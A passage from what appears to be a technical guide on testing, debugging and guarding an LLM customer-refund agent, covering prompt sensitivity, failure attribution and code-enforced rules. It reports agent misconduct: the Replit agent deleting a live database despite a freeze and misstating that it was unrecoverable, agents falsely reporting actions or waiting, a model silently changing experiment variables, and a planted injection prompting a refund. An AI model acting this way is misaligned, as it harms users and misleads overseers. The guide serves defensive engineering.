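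The statistical evidence is also weak. Lin and Liu report an effect size of 0.63, which is the average change divided by how much the change varied between jobs. With 12 jobs, a standard paired test gives $0.63 \times \sqrt{12} \approx 2.18$, just short of the 2.20 needed for significance at the 5% level. They tested three edits, which makes a chance finding more likely. They announce a second set of tests that would correct for this but don't report the results.

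The intervals for the other two edits are wide enough to include moderate effects, so the experiment can't rule those out either. A small study of one agent is a good reason to test for interference, but it doesn't show how common or large interference is.

Lin and Liu argue that such shifts matter because a test that checks only recommendations won't detect them, and an agent makes thousands of decisions. This is a fair concern if someone uses the scores to rank jobs. If the agent makes a yes-or-no decision, a small shift matters only in cases that were already close.

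They also predict that interference will be stronger between modules on similar subjects, and results from *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) fit this. The paper tested pairs of instruction files for the same job, such as two sets of rules for describing a code change. With both files in the context, the model followed one and ignored the other, including rules that didn't conflict with anything. Merging the files got the model to follow both.

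Adding instruction files usually has less effect than that. In *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), giving them to coding agents raised the average pass rate only from 76.59% to 76.93%. But results on a few tasks changed a lot, and some got worse because the file contained much more than the task needed. The shop should therefore look at individual cases as well as the average, and prioritise edits near the refund rules.

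### Whether the sensitivity is a scoring error

Some researchers think much of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from the tests. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, point out that developers train models on many phrasings, so it would be odd if a new one made them perform much worse. They blame rigid scoring, which often marks a correct answer wrong because it isn't in the expected form. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method scores the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than the model's reply, and the layout of the prompt can affect those probabilities.

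Researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 phrasings to test whether the scoring method affects how sensitive models appear to wording. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model assessed the full replies, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more consistent across phrasings. People who checked a sample of the replies mostly agreed with the judge.

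A judge model isn't always necessary. On mathematics problems, scoring code that could recognize different ways of writing the same answer gave results about as stable as the judge's.

Other researchers have found the same problem in their own results. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering, accuracy on one benchmark appeared to fall from at least 70% to below 20%. Their code looked for the answer at the start of the reply or the start of its last line, and correcting it removed most of the drop. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared models on questions about networks, the typical difference between wordings shrank from 25 points to 5 once they read the answer from a marked line instead of the first token.

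This objection probably applies to much of the older evidence, including some of the 76-point difference linked to layout. It is less persuasive for agents. Whether a model called a tool is recorded directly, so the scoring method can't explain why Qwen2.5-72B called one in 3% of attempts in one case and 61% in another. It can't explain the change in the job agent's scores either, because those scores were the behaviour being tested. Dong and colleagues also used code, but their code checked requirements such as word counts, which can be done without finding an answer in a particular place.

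A judge can also make an agent look too stable if it's lenient, as GPT-4o was when it judged compliance with ten rules.

The human checks by Hua and colleagues also contain evidence of real sensitivity. For 73% of the questions, the model was right under all 12 phrasings or wrong under all of them. For the other 27%, the phrasing, or chance, affected whether it answered correctly. On the hardest science benchmark, the affected share was 48%. Average accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

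A modern model's average performance is probably much more stable under small prompt edits than the older studies suggest, but individual answers still change. Even if the average stays at 90%, replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym can change whether a particular customer gets a refund.

### Testing the refund agent

The shop could test one edit of each kind:

| Kind of change | Edit |
|---|---|
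| Rewording | "Do not issue the refund until a manager has approved it for this order" becomes "A manager must approve the refund for this order before you issue it" |
| Layout | The bulleted rules become plain paragraphs |
| Order | The refund rules move from the start of the prompt to the end |
| Unrelated edit | The prompt gains a paragraph about gift wrapping |

A second person should check that each edit preserves the meaning. It is easy to reword "refunds over $200" as "refunds of $200 or more", which changes the rule.

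The test would then go like this:

1. Prepare 800 varied tasks and write down the correct decision for each: refund, transfer or neither. Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026), in *Context2Agent Bench*, pair many of their support requests so that two customers send the same first message but need different outcomes. The shop could do this with orders of $190 and $260, so that an agent that always makes the same choice fails one of them.
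2. Set the threshold before running anything. Here, the shop will tolerate a loss of up to three percentage points in correct decisions, so an edit passes if the whole 95% interval for the change is above −3 points and fails if the whole interval is below it.
3. Run all the tasks twice with the original prompt and once with each edited version, starting from the same data each time. Use code to read the decisions from the tool calls.
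4. Delete the approval rule and run the tasks again. This version should fail. If it passes, the tasks don't test the rule properly.

Setting the threshold first stops the shop from deciding afterwards that a four-point loss is acceptable because everyone prefers the new wording. A serious mistake can have little effect on the average, so the shop should also investigate every unapproved payment above $200, whichever version it came from.

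Suppose the results are as follows, compared with the first run of the original prompt:

| Version | Correct only with the original | Correct only in this run | Change in points | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, second run | 36 | 34 | −0.25 | −2.3 to +1.8 | Pass |
| Rewording | 42 | 30 | −1.5 | −3.6 to +0.6 | Inconclusive |
| Layout | 35 | 37 | +0.25 | −1.8 to +2.3 | Pass |
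| Order | 70 | 22 | −6.0 | −8.3 to −3.7 | Fail |
| Unrelated edit | 37 | 31 | −0.75 | −2.8 to +1.3 | Pass |

The agent got 70 tasks right in only one of the two runs with the original prompt. Without the second run, the developer might have blamed the new layout for the 72 tasks where its results differed from the original prompt's. The new order is clearly worse, so the refund rules should stay at the start. The rewording needs testing on more tasks before the shop adopts it, because the results are compatible with both no change and a loss of more than three points.

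The whole test takes 5,600 conversations, or $560 at ten cents each. That is too much to spend on every punctuation fix, but reasonable before an edit to the refund rules. A shop with less money could start with 100 tasks, though that would reveal only large changes in behaviour. The order test is also worth repeating when the shop changes models, since a different model may follow rules at the end of the prompt better.

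## Tracing a failure to its cause

Tests can show that the refund agent breaks a rule, but the developer still has to work out why. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, unlike a program that stops at the line that failed. For example, the trace of an unapproved refund may end without any error, with the customer thanking the agent.

The visible error may also come long after its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The end of the log shows an unanswered message but not the earlier steps that caused the failure.

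*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of agents that wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data, and found that one wrong step made the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier error in reasoning or planning, so correcting those actions would leave the cause in place.

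Finally, the failure may not recur, so one successful rerun after a useless edit can convince the developer that the edit worked.

### Asking the agent why it failed

The easiest way to look for the cause of a failure is to ask the agent. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) calls this a good tactic because the answer often brings up a piece of context from hundreds of lines earlier. But Breunig warns that a model will almost always apologize to an annoyed user, even if it made a good choice.

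A model asked to explain a failure can work only from the transcript and any stored reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model generates its explanation by the same process as the original output, without access to information about how that process worked. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), an agent had to start its reasoning from the false premise that people don't cause global warming. It still reached almost the same answer as before, so its written reasoning apparently hadn't determined the answer.

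Questioning a model can also change what it says. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and a false objection changed 15% to 34%. An agent's report of its own actions can also be wrong. When Basta, Haghighi and colleagues tested customer-support agents in *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), one small model, Ministral 8B, reported account changes it had not made.

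An agent's explanation of its own failure is a hypothesis the developer can test. If a refund agent writes "I'm sorry, I put speed ahead of approval", the developer can delete anything in its context that encourages speed and see whether the failures stop.

### The procedure

1. Reproduce the failure as a rate. Replay the saved context, with a simulated payment service, and count how many runs fail.
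2. Find the first wrong step in the trace.
3. State a cause specific enough to be wrong. "The agent overlooked a rule" predicts nothing. "The agent pays because a note in its memory mentions an approval" predicts that it will stop paying if the note goes.
4. Change only that.
5. Rerun from that step several times, and do the same without the change for comparison.

The fourth step can go wrong when a developer leaves this work to a coding agent. Breunig found that an offhand remark could lead Claude to change several variables in the next experiment without reporting it. Instructions to keep the variables constant and try one thing at a time largely fixed the problem.

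For the second step, Rahman and colleagues usefully define a mistake as a decision that the agent commits to, that is wrong given what it knew at the time, and that leads away from any path to success. If the order database contains the wrong price and the agent refunds that price, the agent has made no mistake by this definition.

Comparing successful and failed runs can show where they diverge. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that lines up repeated runs by the information the agent has obtained, even if it obtained that information in different ways. For the refund agent, this might be the amount, whether the customer is entitled to a refund, and whether a manager has approved it. Yan and colleagues built the tool with five developers and evaluated it through a case study and interviews, so nobody has measured how much time it saves.

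### How well models find the wrong step by reading

Because traces are long, many researchers have a model read the log and name the step where the run went wrong. The usual test is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive mistake. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the Who&When logs to five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate method, in which a model maps how an error could have spread and judges hypothetical repairs without rerunning anything. Rahman and colleagues used their own, longer runs to test six models.

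| Test | Logs | Correct step named |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Short, about 9 steps | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Long, about 29 steps | 25–39% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Short | 40–52% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Long | 22–31% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software, about 28 steps | 26.8% for the best model |
| Rahman and colleagues | Computer use, about 33 steps | 32.3% for the best model |

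More capable models weren't consistently better. But the long-log percentages from Zheng and colleagues imply a test set of only 28 logs, so one log changes a score by 3.6 points.

Some apparent errors come from the answer key. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and thought the marked step was doubtful in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the key in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark, avoids this problem by inserting 12,326 known errors, each after replaying the start of a successful run.

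Models also stop looking for the cause too soon. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tested them on 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 out of 1 at classifying the cause, and 0.608 after three follow-up requests to challenge its diagnosis and look for evidence it hadn't read. With short logs, there was little left to read, and the follow-up requests often turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

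A model reading the log can therefore suggest where to look, and for a long trace it's worth asking it for several candidates. But *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished transcript can never distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. Telling them apart requires changing the suspected cause and running the agent again.

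### Prompt, harness, model, or tools and data

Before changing anything, the developer should consider which part of the system could be at fault:

| Source | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No rule covers several refunds on one order | Add the rule |
| Harness | It cut the end off a long policy page | Put the missing text back |
| Model | It had both prices and added them wrongly | Try another model or a higher reasoning effort |
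| Tools or data | The database has an old price | Replace the result with the correct one |

These tests don't always separate the sources of failure cleanly. A stronger model may do what the missing rule would have required, so the failures stop even though the prompt still has a gap.

Harness faults are easy to mistake for an agent's bad decisions. Wang and colleagues searched the raw Who&When logs and found that in 26 of the 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent that directed the others. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute all 25 failures to an agent. Some of those agents may also have made mistakes, but changing only their prompts would not have prevented the crashes.

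### Testing a suspected cause by changing the run

DoVer, which Ma and colleagues published in December 2025, automates the test. They applied it mainly to Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator agent plans the work and instructs other agents, such as one that browses the web. It works like this:

1. A model splits the failed run into separate attempts, each starting with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected step and a reason.
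3. It writes a correction to the plan or to one of the orchestrator's instructions.
4. The system restores the state before that step, applies the correction and continues. It does this three times.

A suspected cause counts as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the correction at least twice but make little or no progress. If they don't carry it out, the result is usually inconclusive. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

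| Tasks | Corrections tested | Runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (AssistantBench) | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| General research (GAIA), all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| General research (GAIA), easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

With a different agent system on mathematics problems, 49% of the corrected runs succeeded. For comparison, Ma and colleagues had a model criticize the final answer and try again, but this solved none of 26 failed GAIA tasks.

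A refuted diagnosis saves the developer from fixing the wrong thing. In one run, the model's diagnosis was that the browsing agent couldn't find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. When the agent was told to open the file, it did so and failed again. Inconclusive results can be informative too. Another agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool to do so. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three tasks whose results had been inconclusive.

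A successful correction does not prove what caused the failure. Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could repair the same failure. A detailed new instruction may help the agent work around a problem that lies elsewhere, and the agent might also have succeeded on a second try without any correction.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) accounts for chance by restarting the agent many times from each step, without changing anything, and counting the bad outcomes. The run became committed to failing at the last step where a fresh decision still lowers the failure rate. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent does the harm when it calls the refund tool, but it decided to make that call one step earlier. Shah has checked the method only on artificial cases with known causes.

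Both methods depend on restoring the run accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states, using a fixed script in place of a model, and tools that failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it made every copy match the original. The final outcome was the same throughout, so checking only the outcome would have missed the difference.

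It may be impossible to reproduce a run exactly with a commercial model, which is another reason to rerun the unedited version and compare failure rates. The developer must also restore the simulated shop, because deleting a payment from the agent's history doesn't put the money back in the simulated account.

### Removing rules to find the guilty one

If the prompt seems to be at fault, ablation (removing parts of it and testing the agent again) can show which rule is responsible. Suppose the refund agent has started asking customers for photographs, which no rule mentions. Deleting each of the 40 rules in turn and running the agent 20 times after each deletion takes 800 conversations. Anthropic used ablations after an incident in 2026.

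Searching by halves takes far fewer conversations. The developer deletes 20 rules and runs the test. If the agent still asks for photographs, the rule responsible is among the 20 that remain. Otherwise, it is among the 20 deleted. The number of candidates falls from 40 to 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, so the developer finds the rule after six halvings, using 120 conversations.

Each halving of the prompt needs enough runs, because a single wrong result misdirects the rest of the search. If the agent asks for a photograph in 30% of runs, there is a 3% chance that the behaviour won't appear in ten runs, and a 16% chance of missing it at least once over six halvings. With 20 runs per halving, the total risk falls to about 0.5%. If the failure is breaking a particular rule, that rule has to stay in the prompt throughout, since deleting it would probably make the failure more common.

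Searching for the cause by deleting half the prompt at a time can fail when two rules interact. Suppose rule 7 is "Check the evidence before refunding damaged goods" and rule 31 is "Never rely on the customer's word alone". Neither rule alone makes the agent ask for photographs, but together they do. A random split puts them in different halves 51% of the time, and then deleting either half stops the behaviour. Each half therefore seems to contain the cause, but searching within either one finds nothing.

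Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt invented to shrink the input that makes a program fail, can find two rules that cause a failure only together. If neither half of the prompt reproduces the failure, the method removes smaller pieces and keeps the rest. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear, which here leaves rules 7 and 31. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that the classical method assumes a test gives the same result every time. An agent's results can vary between runs, so each test has to compare failure rates.

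*SkillReducer* (2026), which applies the method to the descriptions of agents' instruction files, also assumes that adding text never reverses a result. A third rule, such as "Keep requests to the customer to a minimum", can violate this assumption by stopping the agent from asking for the photographs.

To confirm the pair, the developer can test all four combinations of the two rules. Suppose the agent asks for photographs in 0% of runs with neither rule, 2% with either one and 40% with both. Deleting either rule removes 38 points, so each looks almost entirely responsible. Shah meets the same problem with steps and divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages a rule's effect over every order in which the rules could be added:

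$$\phi_7 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40 - 2) = 20$$

Each rule gets 20 of the 40 points. The developer can fix the problem by changing whichever rule the shop needs less.

The last check is to restore all the other rules and change only the suspected one. A prompt with three rules is easier to follow than one with 40, so a result from the shortened prompt may not hold for the full one.

### Where errors enter long runs

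In a study published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the point where the error entered. The median point was 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs the error was a wrong decision despite adequate information, and in 26% it was something an agent made up, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed.

In 68 runs, the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan but kept the false belief that the old one was based on.

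The study also judged which controls could have seen the error and reached the part of the system it affected:

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A task description and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping agents that stall or loop | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
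| Human review | 33% |

Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it.

These percentages are estimates of what each control could have reached, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. An independent judge may do worse, because models often fail to find the first mistake in a long run. Claude annotated the records, and no human checked them. In the 88 runs from Who&When, Claude's starting point was within one step of the human label 59% of the time, and it was more often earlier than later. None of the runs changed an outside system, so the study can't show how well these controls would prevent a wrong payment.

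### One refund failure from symptom to cause

A customer returns a $140 kettle and a $120 toaster from the same order. A week later, the shop's accountant notices that the agent refunded both without a manager's approval. The shop hasn't yet written a rule for several refunds on one order.

In the trace, the agent looks up the order, tells the customer "I'll refund the two items separately", refunds $140, refunds $120 and says goodbye. When asked why it didn't get approval, the agent apologizes and says it prioritized the customer's message, "I need this today".

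The developer restores the run to just before the agent announces separate refunds and continues it 40 times. The agent pays the full $260 without approval in 18 of those runs. When the developer restarts just after the announcement instead, the agent pays it without approval in 39 of 40 runs. The accountant saw the payments, but the announcement is therefore the step to investigate.

The fingerprints from the saved runs provide another clue. Two days before the first such payment, the payment company added "Call once for each item" to the description of its refund tool. The developer restarts from before the announcement and tests one change at a time:

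| Change | What it tests | Unapproved payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison | 18 of 40 |
| Delete "I need this today" | The agent's explanation | 17 of 40 |
| Delete the harness's reminder to be brief | Harness | 19 of 40 |
| Use another model | Model | 12 of 40 |
| Restore the old tool description | Tools | 1 of 40 |
| Add a rule that refunds on one order count together | Prompt | 3 of 40 |

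The agent's explanation was wrong. The other model may be slightly better, but a difference of six runs could be due to chance. The new tool description triggered the failure and the gap in the prompt allowed it, so correcting either one nearly eliminates it. The developer corrects both, because the payment company could reword the description again.

The developer then tests the fix on 300 new conversations about orders with several items and a total refund above $200. The old version makes unapproved payments in 121 of them and the corrected version in 2. On 100 orders with smaller totals, the agent pays correctly 97 times before the fix and 98 times after it, so the fix hasn't made it send all refunds to a manager.

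In both remaining failures, the customer mentioned the second item only after the first payment, and the agent left that payment out of the total. The developer could reword the rule again, but a few lines of code would add up the payments correctly every time.

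## Moving rules from the prompt into code

Rewording the prompt again might prevent the refund agent's two remaining failures, but it can't guarantee that the agent will follow its rules. Ordinary code can guarantee this for some rules, usually with a guard, a check that must pass before the harness carries out a tool call.

### Which rules to move

A rule belongs in code if breaking it would cause serious problems and a program can check its condition. Rules that need judgement have to stay in the prompt.

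| Rule | Costly to break? | Can a program check it? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval | Yes | Yes, from payment and approval records | Code |
| Refunds go to the original payment method | Yes | Yes, from the order | Code |
| Refund goods that arrived damaged | Yes | No, someone has to judge the evidence | Prompt, with a limit in code on what a mistake can cost |
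| Use the customer's name in the first message | No | Yes | Either |
| Apologize without overdoing it | No | No | Prompt |

In guidance for its agent-building product, IBM similarly assigns branches, loops and approvals to a workflow engine, and open-ended reasoning to the agent. It also recommends limits that work without judging the case, such as a maximum spend per session. A limit of this kind would suit the rule about damaged goods. IBM advises having a tool directly send any text that must be exact, such as a legal notice, because models paraphrase.

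Many rules will stay in prose. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules for coding agents through the operating system. Of the 217 tasks in the benchmark it used, 196 had no requirement that an operating system could enforce. A shop's payment code has access to more of the relevant facts than an operating system does, so it should be able to enforce a larger share of the refund agent's rules. However, no program can check whether an apology is excessive.

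### A prohibition in words beside an open permission

In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that a freeze on changes was in force. In his own account on SaaStr, Lemkin mentions eleven warnings in capital letters and, more importantly, writes that the agent had direct access to the production database throughout. He had not realized that the preview and the live app shared one database.

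The freeze existed only as text, so the database still accepted the agent's commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, along with a planning-only mode. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, while the published app uses another. If an agent ignored another warning and deleted data, it would delete test data. Changes still need review, because a faulty one could reach customers when somebody publishes it.

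The agent said that it had "panicked", but any agent's account of its own failure is only a hypothesis. The separation works whether or not that explanation is true. The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion couldn't be reversed, but he recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

### Permissions and typed inputs

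Separating the databases is an example of narrow permissions. The agent's software logs in with credentials that allow only certain operations, and the database or payment service rejects everything else. The refund agent could have credentials that let it read orders but not edit prices. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study based on 20 interviews and a wider survey, describes one agent that investigates faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers, and another that has the same access as the user it serves.

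A rule enforced in code holds whatever the model outputs, but it usually covers a kind of action and ignores the circumstances. An agent allowed to issue refunds can still issue the wrong ones. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of policy tests in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so a list of permitted tools would catch none of them. The paper also describes a second model trained to check each call's arguments and context. This model cut successful attacks by 40–44% compared with putting the policy in the agent's prompt, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the policy.

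Tight permissions can also make an agent worse at legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under three increasingly strict sets of restrictions. In most of the extra failures, the agent used up its budget or finished with a wrong solution. A developer who removes a permission should rerun the ordinary tasks too.

Typed inputs restrict the form of a tool call. The refund tool can require the amount to be a positive number and the reason to be one of five listed options, and the harness rejects any call that doesn't fit. Constrained output applies the restriction earlier, while the model is producing the call. At each position, software sets the score $z_i$ of every token that could no longer lead to a valid call to $-\infty$. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, those tokens get a probability of zero, so the model can't give a reason that isn't on the list.

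Both techniques guarantee that the call has the right format, but not that its values are correct, since $26 and $260 are both valid amounts. A better approach is to remove the inputs the model doesn't need to supply. In the run where the agent offered to send $989.70 to the wrong card, the model chose the destination. If the tool has no destination field and code copies the payment method from the order, the model can't make that mistake.

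### A guard for the $200 rule

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives guards a simple standard form, with an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check, and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which asks the user if the recipient isn't a family member. The rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe runs by code-writing agents and added only milliseconds to the running time. The remaining unsafe runs presumably involved actions that no rule described.

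In one test, OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for simulated household robots. About 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. A newer model would probably miss fewer, though a person should still review any rule about payments.

The shop's guard could be this short:

```
issue_refund(order, amount):
    if amount > 200 and not manager_approved(order, amount):
        return "Refused: this refund needs a manager's approval"
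    pay(order, amount)
```

The model can call `issue_refund` but not `pay`. The function `manager_approved` checks for an entry that only a manager can create.

**Claim.** If every refund passes through this guard, no model output can cause a refund above $200 that a manager hasn't approved.

**Proof.** Suppose a refund of amount $a > 200$ has gone out. It passed through the guard, so the guard reached its last line. It reaches that line only if the condition above it is false, which means that either $a \le 200$ or `manager_approved` returned true. Since $a > 200$, the function returned true, so a manager had approved the refund. The model's output appears in this argument only as the values of `order` and `amount`, and the argument holds for all values. ∎

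It therefore holds for a confused model, for one that a customer has tricked, and for next year's model. It also holds after compaction, since the rule is no longer in the context to be lost. But it rests on three assumptions:

- **There is no other route.** The refund agent can also cancel orders. If cancelling a paid order returns the money automatically, the agent can pay out $260 without calling the refund tool.
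- **The data are true.** If the agent can write to the approval record, it can approve its own refunds. The old note in its memory, "Manager has approved refund for this customer", must not count either.
- **The rule is correct.** The code has to express what the shop means by a refund above $200, including for a customer who paid in another currency.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) state much the same conditions for FORGE, a larger enforcement system, and add that the rules must not let the agent alter the enforcement software.

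Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) handle the second assumption sensibly in *NOMOS*. Their guard accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's statements. When checking for a manager's approval, the shop should exclude the customer's messages too. They also prefer rules that block an action until a fact is present over rules that block it when a fact is present, because missing data then stops the action. The refund guard follows this safer pattern, so a large refund waits if the approval record has no entry.

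The third assumption is where the simple guard fails. When the customer returns the $140 kettle and the $120 toaster, the agent makes two calls, and each amount is below $200. Both pass, and $260 goes out without approval. The proof is still valid, because no single refund exceeded $200, but the shop meant the total for the order. This version adds the payments up:

```
issue_refund(order, amount):          # amount must be positive
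    lock(order):
        total = already_refunded(order) + amount
        if total > 200 and total > approved_total(order):
            return "Refused: this refund needs a manager's approval"
        pay(order, amount)
```

The total refunded on an order starts at zero. The guard makes a payment only if the new total is at most $200 or at most the amount a manager has approved for that order, so no sequence of payments can take the total past the larger of those limits. The lock makes a second call wait until the first has finished and recorded its payment. Without it, two simultaneous calls could both read a total of zero and each pay up to the limit. The amount must be positive because a refund of −$100 would lower the total and allow a larger refund later.

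This guard would have stopped both failures that remained after the prompt fix. A customer can still split a claim across two orders, and the shop has to decide whether to count the orders together.

### Workflows that fix the order of steps

A guard on payments doesn't check what the agent did beforehand. If the agent must identify the customer and look at the order before discussing a refund, the shop could use a workflow graph, also called a state machine. Code records the current step and permits only the listed moves:

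```
identify → look up order → judge claim → refund               (total up to $200)

→ await approval → refund

→ explain refusal
```

The model writes the messages and judges the claim, while code determines which step comes next. *GraphFlow* (2026) describes this division in its own system, where the diagram defines the control flow and only marked steps, which involve AI, people or outside systems, can behave unpredictably. This guarantees that the agent can't skip a step, but it may still do a step badly.

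*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that even a perfect checker can keep every run within a procedure only if the system consults it before every step that could be the first departure from that procedure. Checking only the final action isn't enough, because some departures involve no guarded call, such as telling a customer to restart a phone before diagnosing the fault, and a later check can't undo them. In *τ²-Bench*, requirements about the order of steps make up 54% of the telecom policy, but less than 5% of the airline and retail policies.

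PolicyGuide turns each policy into a graph, and a second model tracks the customer's position in it and gives the agent the next step. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the chance that all four attempts succeed (pass^4) rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on average. In telecom it rose from 0.19 to 0.61, while in retail it hardly changed. The second model cost about $0.40 per conversation. PolicyGuide improves average behaviour but does not guarantee that the agent follows the policy, because a model judges whether each step is complete and the agent can get past the check by immediately repeating a refused call.

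Putting the same graph in the agent's own prompt worked much less well. On a subset of 40 tasks per domain, pass^4 rose only from 0.25 to 0.33 in telecom and fell from 0.58 to 0.35 in retail. Dennis and colleagues had better results with a flowchart in the prompt, but they compared it with an agent that received one step at a time, whereas PolicyGuide adds advice to an ordinary agent. Kang and colleagues also checked the final database, which is more relevant to a shop handling refunds than the quality of the conversation.

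Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, separated the effects of showing, telling and enforcing. Their agent managed simulated projects in which a user requested steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned others that were already finished. An attempt succeeded only if the agent made no mistake in the whole project. These are the results for Qwen3-235B on projects with ten steps:

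| What the agent gets | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, based on the project's state | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, and code that refuses wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the agent often repeated steps that the checklist marked as done. With reasoning, the differences between neighbouring rows were not statistically significant, so a capable agent may gain much less from enforcement.

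Enforcement also makes wrong records more harmful. When Zhang and colleagues introduced random errors into the recorded state, success fell from 98% to 72% with about one error per project and to 41% with about two. Another weakness was that enforcement relied on a model to match each request to a step. After a different model reworded the requests, success under enforcement fell from 100% to 78% on the projects they retested.

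The agent also needs to learn of a refusal in the same turn. When an agent using a smaller Qwen model learned of refusals only on the next turn, its replies made 70 of 86 refused actions look completed. Reporting refusals in the same turn eliminated the problem, which is why the refund guard returns its message immediately. This kind of code can refuse an action but can't make the agent take one, so an agent that never offers refunds to entitled customers would pass every check.

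### Policy languages checked at run time

A shop with three guards can keep them as ordinary code. With 50, it may prefer a policy language, which keeps the rules in one place, apart from the tools. Before each action, a policy engine evaluates the rules against the recorded facts and returns a verdict. FORGE uses Datalog, a language developed for querying databases:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
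```

This rule denies action `a` if it is a protected call without an approval. FORGE also records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, so a rule can block an outgoing email if the agent has read both a secret file and an untrusted document. Evaluating the rules always finishes with a definite answer, and software can check them for contradictions before anyone uses them, which is much harder with rules written in English.

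Moving rules into code requires translating the policy, and Yu and colleagues measured the errors a model makes when it does the translation. In their system, 37% of the candidate rules for the airline policy and 13% of those for the retail policy had structural faults. For example, the instruction to authenticate the user first became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Code that compared each rule with the tools' inputs repaired or rejected such faulty rules without using a model.

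Other mistakes produce rules that look structurally correct. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. To find such errors, Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over recorded conversations from an agent without guards. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The shop can test a guard on its own stored traces in the same way before switching it on.

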